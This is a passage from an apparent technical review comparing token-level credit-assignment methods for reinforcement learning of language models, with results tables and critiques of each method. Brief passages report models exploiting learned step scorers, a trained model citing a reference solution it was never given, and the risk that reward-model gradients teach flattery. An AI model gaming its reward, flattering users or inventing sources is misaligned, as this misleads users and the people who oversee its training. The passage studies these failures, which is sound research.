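DeepSeek's last objection is that models inevitably learn to exploit a learned scorer, and that retraining the scorer complicates the process. Cheng and colleagues saw exploitation in every run that relied on step rewards alone. Step rewards did help alongside outcome rewards, both in their runs that combined the two and in Setlur and colleagues' experiments, but those models had at most 9 billion parameters, far fewer than R1. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise warns against using a learned step scorer as the main reward.

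*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) drops the learned scorer. The model builds a solution from operations with declared input and output types, and software checks each operation. This removes the need for step labels, and there is no scoring network for the model to exploit. But an operation can pass the type check and be wrong for the problem, so the check can catch malformed steps but does not measure progress.

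## Training experiments that update only high-entropy tokens

Step scorers need labels or a second network. A simpler approach uses the model's own probabilities to find high-entropy tokens, where the probability was spread over several options. Training can skip a position where the model gave one token nearly all the probability, because the choice there probably had little effect on the outcome.

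### Forking tokens

Token entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. If the possible next tokens have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy at position $t$ is

$$H_t = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j .$$

With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.06 at a position where one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%. It is 0.69 for an even choice between two tokens and log 4, or 1.39, for an even choice among four. Entropy is calculated from the probabilities of all the possible tokens at a position, so it doesn't depend on which one the model then samples.

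At most positions in a language model's written reasoning, the next token is close to certain. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured entropy at more than a million positions in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Just over half had an entropy below 0.01, which means one token had a probability of about 99.9% or more. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, which is slightly less than the entropy of an even choice between two tokens.

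The words with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "since" and "suppose". Word endings and pieces of code or formulas had the lowest. Wang, Yu and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens *forking tokens* because they seem to set the direction of the reasoning, while most other tokens continue in a direction already set. But the word alone doesn't determine whether a token has high entropy. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization*, found many word stems at both high and low entropy.

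To test the idea, Wang, Yu and colleagues changed the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, separately at the forks and at other positions. Lowering it hurt accuracy more at the forks than elsewhere. Raising it worked better at the forks than elsewhere, where it could produce nonsense. Some of this difference follows from how temperature works, since lowering it barely changes a choice that is already 99.9% certain.

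Yu, Li and colleagues, who developed EP-GRPO, instead altered a model's responses to 2,460 MATH problems it had solved, randomly replacing 5% of the tokens in each response. Replacing the highest-entropy tokens reduced accuracy more than 3.5 times as much as replacing the lowest-entropy ones. This shows where random errors do the most harm, but the tokens the model would plausibly write at those positions may differ much less in their effects.

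### Training on a fifth of the tokens

Wang, Yu and colleagues then trained Qwen models on mathematics with DAPO, using either all tokens or only the 20% with the highest entropy in each batch, and kept everything else the same. DAPO is a version of GRPO that gives every token in a group equal weight, lets probabilities rise further than they can fall before clipping, and skips questions whose responses are all correct or all incorrect. Each cell below gives the result with all tokens, then with the top 20%.

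| Model size | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six tests | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 33.3% → 34.6% | 25.4% → 26.3% | 53.7% → 54.2% | 4,022 → 5,508 |
| 14 billion | 45.2% → 50.4% | 38.1% → 42.9% | 61.4% → 64.4% | 4,752 → 7,628 |
| 32 billion | 55.8% → 63.5% | 45.6% → 56.7% | 66.6% → 70.7% | 5,849 → 7,227 |

The average gain grew from 0.5 points in the smallest model to 4.1 in the largest. The 11-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to about three more problems solved. The largest model also did better on programming problems, although its training questions were mostly mathematical.

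Training the 8-billion-parameter model on the other 80% of tokens made it substantially worse. At that size, results were similar whether training kept 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. In the two larger models, keeping 10% was slightly worse than keeping 20%, and using all the tokens was clearly worse.

Liu, Liu and colleagues later used the same mask as a baseline. It improved average accuracy by 0.2 points in an 8-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points in a 14-billion-parameter one, so the gain was again larger in the larger model, though both gains were smaller than before. Size can't be the only factor, though, because the mask in Segment Policy Optimization, which selects tokens by their probability, also helped GRPO in a model with only 1.1 billion parameters.

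### High entropy permits credit but doesn't show that it is due

Much of this happens because near-certain tokens produce small updates, whatever credit they receive. If 20 of every 100 tokens are even choices between two words and the other 80 are 99.9% certain, the 80 contribute less than 2% of the total squared gradient on the logits. Real responses also contain many tokens in between, but it is still unsurprising that a model can learn from the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy and struggles to learn from the rest. The improvement in the larger models is harder to explain.

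*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) shows mathematically that learning whether a response succeeded can't, on average, change the estimated token probabilities much at a low-entropy position. Larger changes are possible at high-entropy positions but not guaranteed, so these positions are only candidates for credit.

In the earlier example, the opening word and the method are each an even choice between two options, so both pass the entropy cutoff of 0.672, although only the method affects the result. The mask keeps both, and each still receives the full credit of the response, so the training signal for "Okay" is as noisy as before.

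The mask also discards useful corrections to confident errors. Suppose the model follows "7 × 6 =" with "48" 95% of the time and "42" the rest of the time, and only "42" leads to a correct answer. The entropy is 0.20, so this position would fall below the cutoff. With all tokens included, the expected push on the raw score of "42" is 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.048, about a third of the push toward method A.

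*Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) proposes combining entropy with the probability of the token drawn, which could single out a surprising "42" at a predictable position. But as shown earlier, such a weight can favor rare words that don't help, unlike a weight that depends only on the prefix. Wang, Yu and colleagues come close to a prefix-only weight by setting one entropy cutoff for a whole batch. *EARL* (2025), which trains models to write hardware designs, sets the cutoff within each response, so later text has more influence on which tokens are updated.

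### GTPO and GRPO-S

Tan and Pan (2025), in *GTPO and GRPO-S*, keep all the tokens and adjust their rewards. In the first version of GTPO, token $t$ of a successful response $i$ earns

$$\tilde r_{i,t} = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2\, d_t\, \frac{H_{i,t}}{\sum_k H_{k,t}},$$

where the sum covers the successful responses, $d_t$ is the number of them that reach position $t$, and $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = 1$. Tokens in failed responses earn zero. Training then subtracts the mean reward over all tokens and divides by the standard deviation.

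If both $\alpha$ values are 0.5 and two successful responses have entropies of 1.2 and 0.4 at their 40th token, those tokens receive rewards of 1.25 and 0.75. But the 40th tokens of two responses may belong to unrelated steps, so each token's bonus depends partly on what the other response contains at that position.

GRPO-S applies the same idea to whole responses, using their average entropy. All tokens in a response still get the same credit, so this is uniform credit with a different reward. If two methods always give the right answer, GRPO-S favors the one whose text is less predictable. Tan and Pan exclude entropy from the gradient calculation so that the model can't raise its reward just by making its probabilities more even. The incentive remains in GRPO-S, because training still reinforces early choices that lead to uncertain text.

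Tan and Pan compared both methods with DAPO on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Entropy rebounded, responses grew longer, and the average reward of the best 16 and best 32 responses was higher. The first version of GTPO improved accuracy on hard problems but reduced it on easy ones. They attributed this to relying too much on entropy, so they limited the weights and added a length penalty.

A second version also divides the penalty within failed responses in proportion to $1/H$, where $H$ is the token's entropy. This penalizes confident choices more than uncertain ones, which could help with errors like "48". But a word ending with an entropy of 0.001 gets a thousand times the weight of a choice with an entropy of 1, and most such endings are harmless.

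### HAPO

Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization (HAPO), from Liu, Liu and colleagues, uses entropy in several parts of training. It samples more randomly at high-entropy positions and less randomly elsewhere. It also lets the probabilities of high-entropy tokens rise further before clipping, and those of low-entropy tokens fall further. Separately, it computes the baseline over all the tokens in a group, which gives long responses more weight.

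HAPO's remaining component changes credit within a response. It increases the advantage of a high-entropy token only if its probability has moved noticeably since sampling, and reduces the advantage of a low-entropy token only if its probability has hardly moved. Liu, Liu and colleagues take movement as a sign that a token needs a larger update. The movement could also come from an earlier noisy update, which HAPO would then amplify.

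On six mathematics tests, HAPO beat DAPO by 2 to 4 points on average in each of four Qwen models and by 3 to 4 points in two Llama models. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Liu, Liu and colleagues also tested the components separately:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| DAPO | 47.0% |
| DAPO with adjusted clipping | 48.0% |
| DAPO with entropy-weighted credit | 48.3% |
| DAPO with the new baseline | 48.6% |
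| DAPO with adjusted sampling | 48.9% |
| All four changes (HAPO) | 50.0% |

In HAPO, entropy-weighted credit added 1.3 points on its own, and changing only how the model samples added 1.9. HAPO's total gain therefore does not measure the effect of finer credit alone.

### EP-GRPO adds a direction

Entropy can show that the model had a choice, but not whether it chose well. EP-GRPO therefore combines an entropy weight with a second signal, based on whether the model has become more or less confident in a token than a fixed reference model. The outcome of the response determines how to interpret the change:

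| | Correct response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| More confident than the reference | Strongest reward | Strongest penalty |
| Less confident than the reference | Mild penalty | Mild reward |

EP-GRPO normalizes these signals among tokens at a similar stage of the reasoning. It defines the stage by the entropy accumulated so far, which is a more sensible basis for comparison than GTPO's token count.

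Yu, Li and colleagues report better accuracy than GRPO on mathematics problems. But the added direction doesn't come from checking the step, so a wrong step gets the strongest reward if the model has grown confident in it and the answer turns out right.

The second signal also works when every response in a group earns the same reward, which happened in 59% of training steps in one logged GRPO run. In a group where every answer is correct, it rewards the tokens that training has already made more likely. If "Okay" had become more common by chance, EP-GRPO would tend to make it even more common, whereas GRPO would not.

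### HICRA rewards planning phrases

In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) choose tokens by their role instead of their entropy. Their method, Hierarchy-Aware Credit Assignment (HICRA), looks for planning phrases such as "let's try a different approach". They identified these by collecting phrases of three to five tokens from successful solutions, grouping those with similar meanings, and keeping the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions.

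More than half of the planning tokens had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of the high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the others reflected different ways to word a sentence or carry out a calculation. This is the best evidence here that high entropy often marks choices that matter little, though it relies on a list of phrases rather than measured effects. Tan and Pan also concede that routine steps can have high entropy simply because there are many ways to word them.

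HICRA directly encourages planning language, whether or not the plan helps, by changing the advantage of each token in a planning phrase from $A$ to $A + 0.2\,|A|$. An advantage of +0.5 becomes +0.6, and one of −0.5 becomes −0.4. If the model gets a question right half the time, a planning phrase that doesn't affect its chance of success therefore receives an average credit of +0.1. Even a planning phrase that lowered the chance of success to 41% would receive more credit on average than ordinary text that left it at 50%.

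HICRA still improved accuracy in most tests. Its average lead over GRPO across six mathematics benchmarks was 2 to 4 points for three 4-billion-parameter Qwen models and 0.5 points for a Llama model. Results for a fifth model are less trustworthy, because HICRA's scores on four of the six benchmarks are identical to those listed for another method. Wang, Xu and colleagues don't report a comparison that gives the same bonus to randomly chosen phrases, which would show whether the choice of planning phrases matters.

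### Better credit, exploration or step size

A random token mask is a useful control for the entropy mask. *Not all tokens are needed (NAT)* (2026) proves that a random mask, like the random cuts in *PS-PPO*, leaves the average update unchanged if the kept tokens get suitably larger weights, though it adds noise.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, ran this control on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model:

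| Tokens used in training | AIME | MATH | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.8% | 71.8% | 34.4% |
| Random 20% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 33.7% |
| Highest-entropy 20% | 1.8% | 74.4% | 34.4% |

The averages differ by less than the variation between repeated runs, so at this size, matching full training with a fifth of the tokens doesn't show that the mask selected the important ones. Entropy does matter at the other extreme, since training on the lowest-entropy 20% left accuracy near zero on most tests. A mask that kept only the first 20% of each response also failed, and one that kept only the last 20% did worse than full training.

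The entropy mask's poor AIME score contrasts with the gains that Wang, Yu and colleagues found. But the setups differ a lot, and their 8-billion-parameter model reached 33% on AIME 2024 even without the mask. More importantly, neither group reports the most obvious experiment, a random mask at 14 or 32 billion parameters, where the entropy mask seemed to help.

Wang, Yu and colleagues suggest that the mask helps by encouraging exploration, keeping the model's choices varied. Average entropy during training was higher when they updated the top 20% of tokens by entropy than when they updated the top 10%, the top 50% or all tokens. HAPO's gain from sampling alone shows that exploration can produce improvements of a similar size. However, Wang, Xu and colleagues found that an entropy bonus at every token made responses more varied but not more accurate. That bonus also adds randomness where the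 model should be certain, so their result doesn't rule out a benefit from exploration at high-entropy tokens.

A better test would keep entropy equal in the masked and unmasked runs. This could be done with a control like the one in *STARE* (2026), which adjusts token weights to hold entropy near a target. The test would also have to match response length, because the mask made responses 24% to 61% longer. If the mask's advantage then disappeared, it probably came from exploration or longer reasoning.

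A mask can also change how far each update moves the model. Wang, Yu and colleagues divide by the total number of tokens, so each kept token has the same weight as before. Li, Wu and colleagues divide by the number of kept tokens in their main masked runs, which makes each weight about five times as large. Their optimizer, AdamW, rescales gradients by their recent size, so it should cancel much of a constant increase like this, but other settings such as gradient clipping complicate the effect.

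They compared the two divisors only for masks based on attention entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier text. Attention entropy is nearly unrelated to token entropy (correlation −0.19). Training on the tokens with the highest attention entropy gave weak results with the first divisor and was unstable with the second. A fair test of the token-entropy mask would use both divisors and tune the learning rate separately for each run.

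In another experiment, Li, Wu and colleagues kept every token but changed the tokens' weights during training. Average accuracy rose from 34.4% to 37.2% when the emphasis moved from low to high attention entropy, and to 36.9% when it moved from high to low. These similar gains suggest that changing the weights during training may matter more than which tokens are emphasized first. In *Not only where, But when*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also beat GRPO, without using entropy. They trained on the ends of responses first and gradually added earlier tokens.

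Researchers could test the better-credit explanation directly by sampling continuations after each plausible next token at high- and low-entropy positions and comparing the success rates. This would show how often the choice of token at a high-entropy position changes the outcome, and how many consequential errors the entropy mask excludes from the update. They could then train with a mask based on those effects and compare it with the entropy mask at the same response length and level of exploration. None of the studies of these methods reports either experiment.

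## Training experiments that divide the final reward among tokens

A token has the same entropy whether the answer turns out right or wrong. Other methods divide the final reward among the tokens by estimating how much each one contributed. Most get these estimates from a trained scorer or the language model itself, so they don't need to sample continuations.

### RUDDER credits changes in a prediction

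Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, developed this idea for game-playing agents that may wait a long time for a reward. They train a network to predict the final reward after every step of an attempt. Each step's new reward is the change in the prediction, and a payment at the end makes up for any remaining error. Write $g_t$ for the prediction after token $t$ and $g_0$ for the prediction from the prompt alone. Then

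$$r_t = g_t - g_{t-1}, \qquad r_{\text{end}} = R - g_T .$$

These rewards add up to $R - g_0$. RUDDER also includes $g_0$ in the first step's reward, so the total is exactly $R$.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing the reward leaves the best policy unchanged if the new rewards add up to the original reward in every attempt. Each policy then keeps the same expected total reward, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The condition holds even if the predictor is poor, because the reward at the last step makes up any difference from the original total.

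The effect of the new rewards also depends on how training uses them. If training credits each token with the sum of the rewards from that token on, the prediction acts as a baseline, as in potential-based shaping, and a poor predictor affects only the noise in the gradient estimate.

Crediting a token only with its own change in prediction removes the noise from later text, but the credit is correct on average only if the predictions are accurate. In the example of the two opening words, suppose the network predicts 0.7 after "Okay" and 0.5 after "Well", although the model succeeds half the time after either. "Okay" then gets +0.2 every time it appears, and "Well" gets 0. If training also counts the later rewards, both words get zero credit on average.

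Adding RUDDER to PPO sped up learning in 32 of 52 Atari games and slowed it in the other 20. It raised final scores in 29 games and lowered them in 23. The improvement was clearest in games with long delays before the reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that redistributing the reward can introduce spurious rewards.

### Dividing a reward model's score

Developers who train assistants on human preferences usually score each complete response with a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between responses. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces Attention Based Credit (ABC), which divides this score among the tokens in proportion to the network's attention weights. These weights determine how much the network draws on each token when computing the score. If a response scores 2 and a token has 10% of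 the attention, that token earns 0.2.

Chan and colleagues argue that ABC can't change which policy is best because it is potential-based shaping. Such shaping requires a potential that depends only on the text so far, but theirs multiplies the attention on the tokens so far by the score of the finished response. The text so far doesn't determine either number, so the usual guarantee doesn't apply.

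Suppose the model has written an opening and can continue in two ways, one that scores 0.8 overall and one that scores 0.6. In the better response, half of the reward model's attention goes to the opening, which leaves 0.4 for the continuation. In the worse one, a tenth goes to the opening, which leaves 0.54. The token rewards add up to the response's score in both cases, but training favors the worse continuation because it earns more reward.

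A fixed total is therefore not enough to make the update unbiased. The share that goes to earlier tokens must also not depend on what the model writes later. RUDDER's rewards meet this condition, but ABC's don't.

Chan and colleagues compared ABC with a single reward at the end of the response and with the same reward spread evenly over it. All the runs used PPO with a critic, so none gave every token the same credit. The table gives the average reward during training.

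| Task and model | Reward at the end | Evenly spread | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue, OpenLLaMA (7 billion parameters) | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

Spreading the reward evenly across tokens doesn't distinguish the tokens that mattered, but it produced 86% of ABC's gain in dialogue, so much of the benefit there probably came from giving the critic an easier prediction task. ABC's attention weights are never negative, so a rude sentence in an otherwise good response still receives a positive reward.

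*RED* (2024) instead credits each token with the change it makes to the reward model's score. If a token raises the score of the text so far from 0.3 to 0.7, it earns 0.4. This resembles RUDDER with the reward model as the predictor. However, a model trained to score complete responses may be unreliable on fragments. *RED* tested Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on question answering, summarization, and making responses more helpful and less harmful. It reports consistent improvements over methods with a single final reward, including PPO and RLOO.

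A later comparison instead favored GRPO over RED. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* reran RED on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it with AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's responses with reference responses. RED won 13.2% of these comparisons and GRPO won 37.4%. The developers of a competing method did the rerun, and they may not have tuned RED as carefully as its own developers did.

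### Shapley values for two segments

If a segment's credit is the change in score when it is added, that credit depends on the order in which segments are added. *SCAR* (2025) removes this dependence with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a group's earnings among its members. A segment's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the score, averaged over every possible order of adding the segments.

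Suppose a user asks for directions to a library, and the response gives the first half of the route and then the second half. An empty response scores 0, the first half alone scores 0.3, the second half alone scores 0.1, and the two together score 0.9.

| Order of adding the segments | Credit for the first half | Credit for the second half |
|---|---|---|
| First half, then second half | 0.3 | 0.6 |
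| Second half, then first half | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.55 | 0.35 |

Shapley values always add up to the total score, and a segment that never changes the score gets zero. Computing them exactly requires a score for every subset of segments, which means 1,024 scores for ten segments, so SCAR estimates them from a sample. Zhang suggests that SCAR could be a gold standard for checking methods that need less computation.

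But a fair division of one response's score can be a bad guide for training. Suppose the model could also follow the first half of the route by repeating the whole route from the start. The full route alone scores 0.8, but the combined response scores only 0.5 because it is repetitive. The repetition's Shapley value is 0.5, the average of what it adds alone (0.8) and what it adds after the first half (0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2). The proper second half gets only 0.35, so training that credits each segment with its own Shapley value will favor the repetition, even though the whole response is worse.

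### OAR raises the weight of influential tokens

Questions with checkable answers often need no reward model, so there may be no scorer to inspect. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, measure how much each token influences the model's own final answer. Their method, OAR, replaces one token with a meaningless padding symbol, leaves the rest of the reasoning as it was, and recomputes the model's probabilities for the answer. The token's score is

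$$I_t = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P \,\|\, P^{(t)}\big),$$

where $P$ and $P^{(t)}$ are the answer probabilities before and after the replacement. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero if the two are identical and grows as they move apart. OAR lowers the weights of tokens with low scores, raises those of tokens with high scores, and rescales the weights to average 1 within the response. It then multiplies each token's GRPO advantage by its weight.

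Masking every token in turn is slow. A faster version adds a little noise to the tokens' internal representations and uses a single gradient calculation to estimate how strongly each token affects the answer. In the update phase, the masking version took 4.2 times as long per token as GRPO, while the gradient version took 1.4 times as long.

Li, Kang and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. They also tried random weights and weights based on entropy. The table gives average scores in percent.

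| Method | 7B | Math-7B | Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.3 | 57.3 | 47.8 |
| Random weights | 51.1 | 56.8 | 47.8 |
| Entropy weights | 52.5 | 57.9 | 48.9 |
| OAR, gradient version | 53.2 | 59.2 | 49.2 |
| OAR, masking version | 53.7 | 59.5 | 49.7 |

The gains of about 2 points over GRPO are consistent but depend on the settings. In a test of four thresholds for raising or lowering a weight, only one beat GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. The version that only raised weights became unstable.

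Li, Kang and colleagues prove that OAR reduces gradient noise at tokens that have no influence on the answer. But rescaling increases the noise at other tokens. As the derivation on token-dependent weights showed, weights that average 1 within each response can still change which tokens training favors. OAR's scores are also never negative, so they can't distinguish tokens that help from tokens that harm the answer. If a correct "60" strongly influences a wrong total, OAR increases the penalty on "60".

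### Attribution and causal contribution

OAR's attribution score measures what the model responded to when it produced the answer from a finished text. It does not measure a token's causal contribution, which is what would have changed if the model had written a different token and continued from there.

The effect of masking a token can differ greatly from the token's advantage. Suppose a model answers 17 × 6 with "10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 42, total 102". Masking the first "10" probably has little effect on the answer, because the results 60, 42 and 102 remain, yet splitting 17 into 10 and 7 may have made the problem easy. Masking "102" may change the answer a lot, but the model would nearly always write "102" at that point, so the token's advantage is close to zero.

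Arjona-Medina and colleagues call the first of these errors "explaining away". A predictor can infer the result from a later state without crediting the earlier action that caused it. In RUDDER, they try to avoid this by giving the network the differences between successive states, so that a later input doesn't carry a full record of earlier ones.

Li, Kang and colleagues checked OAR against a causal test. In 500 responses, they replaced tokens with the model's second choice and let the model finish the response by always picking the most likely next token. Both versions of OAR were much better than entropy at finding the tokens whose replacement changed whether the answer was correct. This is good evidence that OAR's scores contain causal information. But the test uses only one alternative token and one continuation, while an advantage averages over everything the model might write.

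### CSCR lowers the weight of sensitive tokens

He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, reduce the weight of tokens that they call sensitive. Their method, Counterfactual Sensitivity Credit Reallocation (CSCR), adds a verdict to the prompt and recomputes the probability of each token in the response. One verdict declares the response correct and praises it lavishly, while the other declares it wrong and condemns it. If $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the resulting changes in the token's log-probability, its sensitivity is

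$$s_t = \max\big(|z_t^{+}|,\, |z_t^{-}|\big).$$

CSCR gives tokens with a sensitivity below 0.05 a weight of 1. Above 0.05, the weight falls gradually toward 0.8. CSCR then rescales the weights to average 1.

In a sample of 400 responses, He and colleagues found that 91% to 96% of the tokens whose probability changed noticeably under both verdicts moved in the same direction after praise as after criticism. If the verdicts revealed which tokens had helped, these probabilities should have moved in opposite directions. The largest changes were mostly in words such as "But", "Wait" and "Therefore", while digits and arithmetic symbols barely changed.

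He et al. also tested whether the direction of these changes could guide training. They gave the model the correct answer and used the resulting change in each token's probability to decide whether training should raise or lower the probability of the most affected tokens. This reversed GRPO's direction for only about 1.5% to 5% of tokens, but every run collapsed within about 30 updates.

On five mathematics competitions, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 53.7% with CSCR and 49.0% with GRPO. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 73.3% with CSCR and 71.2% with GRPO. The larger gains that He and colleagues print beside most of CSCR's scores are relative to the model before training.

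Slightly raising the weights of the same tokens also beat GRPO, though by less, so the case for lowering them is weaker than the scores suggest. Stronger reductions made training collapse. CSCR also produced longer responses than GRPO, so some of its gain may come from longer reasoning. Giving the same set of weights to random positions would help separate these explanations.

### Do OAR and CSCR conflict?

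OAR gives more weight to sensitive tokens and CSCR gives them less, but "sensitive" has a different meaning in each. OAR measures how a token affects the answer, while CSCR measures how a verdict affects a token. Two plausible cases show the difference:

| Token | Effect of masking it on the answer | Effect of a verdict on its probability | Weight in OAR | Weight in CSCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "42" after "7 × 6 =" | Large | Small | Raised | Slightly raised |
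| "Wait" before a routine check | Small | Large | Lowered | Lowered |

Both methods would therefore shift credit from "Wait" to "42", so their results needn't conflict. Neither paper measures both scores on the same responses, so neither shows how often the scores agree.

CSCR is harder to reconcile with the entropy mask, which keeps uncertain words such as "wait" and drops predictable digits. But CSCR removes at most a fifth of a token's weight before rescaling, and larger reductions failed, so its results don't imply that training can ignore words like "wait".

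### Self-Distilled RLVR compares probabilities with and without the answer

In self-distillation, the same model acts as teacher and student. The teacher is given privileged information, such as a reference solution, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy peaked within 20 training steps and then fell. The trained model also began to cite a "reference solution" that was not in its input.

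Their alternative, RLSD, uses the correctness of the response to decide whether to push its tokens up or down, and uses the teacher only to adjust the size of each push. The teacher's prompt adds only the correct final answer. Let $\rho_t$ be a token's probability with the answer in the prompt divided by its probability without it. The token's basic weight is $\rho_t$ in a correct response and $1/\rho_t$ in a wrong one.

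This ratio would measure the advantage exactly if seeing the answer had the same effect as keeping only the model's successful responses. By Bayes' rule, $\rho_t$ would then equal $Q(s_t,y_t)/V(s_t)$, and the advantage would be

$$A(s_t,y_t) = V(s_t)\,(\rho_t - 1).$$

In the earlier example, the model picks method A in 50% of all attempts and 80% of successful ones. The ratio is 1.6, which gives an advantage of 0.5 × 0.6 = +0.3. "Okay" is equally common in successes and failures, so its ratio is 1 and its advantage is zero.

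However, a model that knows the answer may write differently from one that happened to succeed. He et al. repeated their test with correct and incorrect reference solutions and again found that both moved most tokens in the same direction. The ratio may therefore reflect how a model writes when it is given a solution, not only which tokens lead to success.

Such a change in style would bias the credit. RLSD limits its basic weight to between 0.8 and 1.2, and at the start of training it averages the result with 1. Suppose that seeing the answer makes "Okay" 1.5 times as likely, although the word doesn't affect whether the response is correct. At the start of training, its weight is 1.1 in correct responses and 0.9 in wrong ones. If the model succeeds half the time and the baseline is 0.5, "Okay" gets an average credit of 0.5 × 1.1 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = +0.05.

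*OPPO*, by Li, Miao and colleagues, accumulates the same ratio into a running estimate of success, which can also assign hindsight credit from a single response. With exact ratios, the credits would add up to $R - V(x)$. According to the paper, this holds only before clipping, normalization and the step that forces each credit to match the sign of the outcome. Even if the total is correct, individual credits can be wrong, because errors at different tokens can cancel out.

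Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that accepts images as input. On five tests of visual reasoning, it averaged 56.2% with RLSD, 53.9% with GRPO and 51.5% before training. RLSD also scored higher after 200 training steps than GRPO did after 400.

This gain is large for such a small intervention. The weights started between 0.9 and 1.1, and Yang and colleagues reduced the adjustment to zero over the first 50 steps, so the other 150 used uniform credit. Early changes can affect the rest of a run, but ruling out chance would require repeated runs. In He and colleagues' mathematics experiments, RLSD averaged 0.4 points below GRPO with the smaller model and 1.9 points below with the larger one.

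### Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment uses gradients

*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* applies to preference training, where a reward model scores the responses. Its method, DATC, uses the gradient of that score to predict what would happen if a sampled token became slightly more likely and its alternatives less likely. If $d_t$ is the predicted change in score and $A$ is the response's GRPO advantage, the token's weight is

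$$w_t = T\,\frac{e^{A d_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{A d_k/\tau}},$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. The weights average 1, and DATC prevents any of them from exceeding a set limit, which was 4 in the main experiments. In a good response, the tokens with the highest $d_t$ get the largest upward push. In a bad one, those with the lowest $d_t$ get the largest downward push.

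Unlike attention weights and OAR's scores, $d_t$ can be negative, so it can identify a bad phrase in a good response. It is still an attribution, because the calculation holds the rest of the response fixed, even though a different token would often lead the model to write something else afterward.

The experiments started from lightly fine-tuned base models and from finished chat models. The table gives win rates against reference responses on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, a similar test with harder requests.

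| Starting model | AlpacaEval, GRPO | AlpacaEval, DATC | Arena-Hard, GRPO | Arena-Hard, DATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 37.4% | 49.6% | 28.5% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, chat | 72.8% | 73.7% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 9.7% | 12.6% | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 21.6% | 27.1% | 8.4% | 9.4% |

DATC added 6% to 9% to total computing time. Its scores are averages of three runs. For the Qwen chat model, its leads over GRPO are smaller than the standard deviation across those runs, so they are weak evidence of an improvement.

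In a control experiment with the Qwen base model, shuffling DATC's weights among the tokens of each response reduced the AlpacaEval win rate from 49.6% to 32.6%, below GRPO's 37.4%. Shuffling kept the same set of weights, so DATC's gain depended on which tokens received which weights. OAR's random weights are a weaker control because they didn't reproduce the distribution of OAR's own weights.

The reward model's gradients were thus useful for assigning credit, but only as measured by that reward model's scores. If it scores flattery too highly, DATC can give extra credit to flattering words and teach flattery faster, unless a separate correction removes the reward model's spurious dependence on those words.

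## Finer credit against more samples at equal cost

A developer with extra compute can either estimate the value of each step in a few responses or generate more responses and give each of them uniform credit. Suppose the software cuts a 1,000-token response at 10 evenly spaced points and samples nine continuations from each point. The continuations are 500 tokens long on average, so all 90 take about 45,000 tokens, enough to generate 45 more responses of the same length as the original.

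For a step that doesn't affect the result, generating more responses can reduce the variance of the credit far more than sampling continuations. Suppose the model succeeds half the time both before and after the step. Uniform credit with a perfect baseline then has a variance of 0.25. If the step's credit is instead the difference between two estimates, each from nine continuations, its variance is 2 × 0.25/9, or about 0.056, which is a 4.5-fold reduction. If the developer generates 45 more responses instead, and the same step occurs in all of them, the variance of its average credit falls 46-fold.

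Adding continuations doesn't make finer credit as efficient as sampling more responses. With $K$ continuations per cut, the variance falls by a factor of $K/2$, but the method uses as much compute as $5K$ responses.

Continuations reduce noise more than 45 extra responses do when the result is nearly settled, with the chance of success above about 97.5% or below about 2.5%. For example, if the model succeeds 99% of the time both before and after a useless step, uniform credit with a baseline of 0.5 has a mean square of 0.25. Credit estimated from nine continuations per cut has a mean square of about 0.0022, which is 114 times smaller. The result may be nearly settled for much of a long answer, since Zhai and colleagues found that most steps in correct responses came after the model could first give the right answer.

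### Costs and savings missing from this budget

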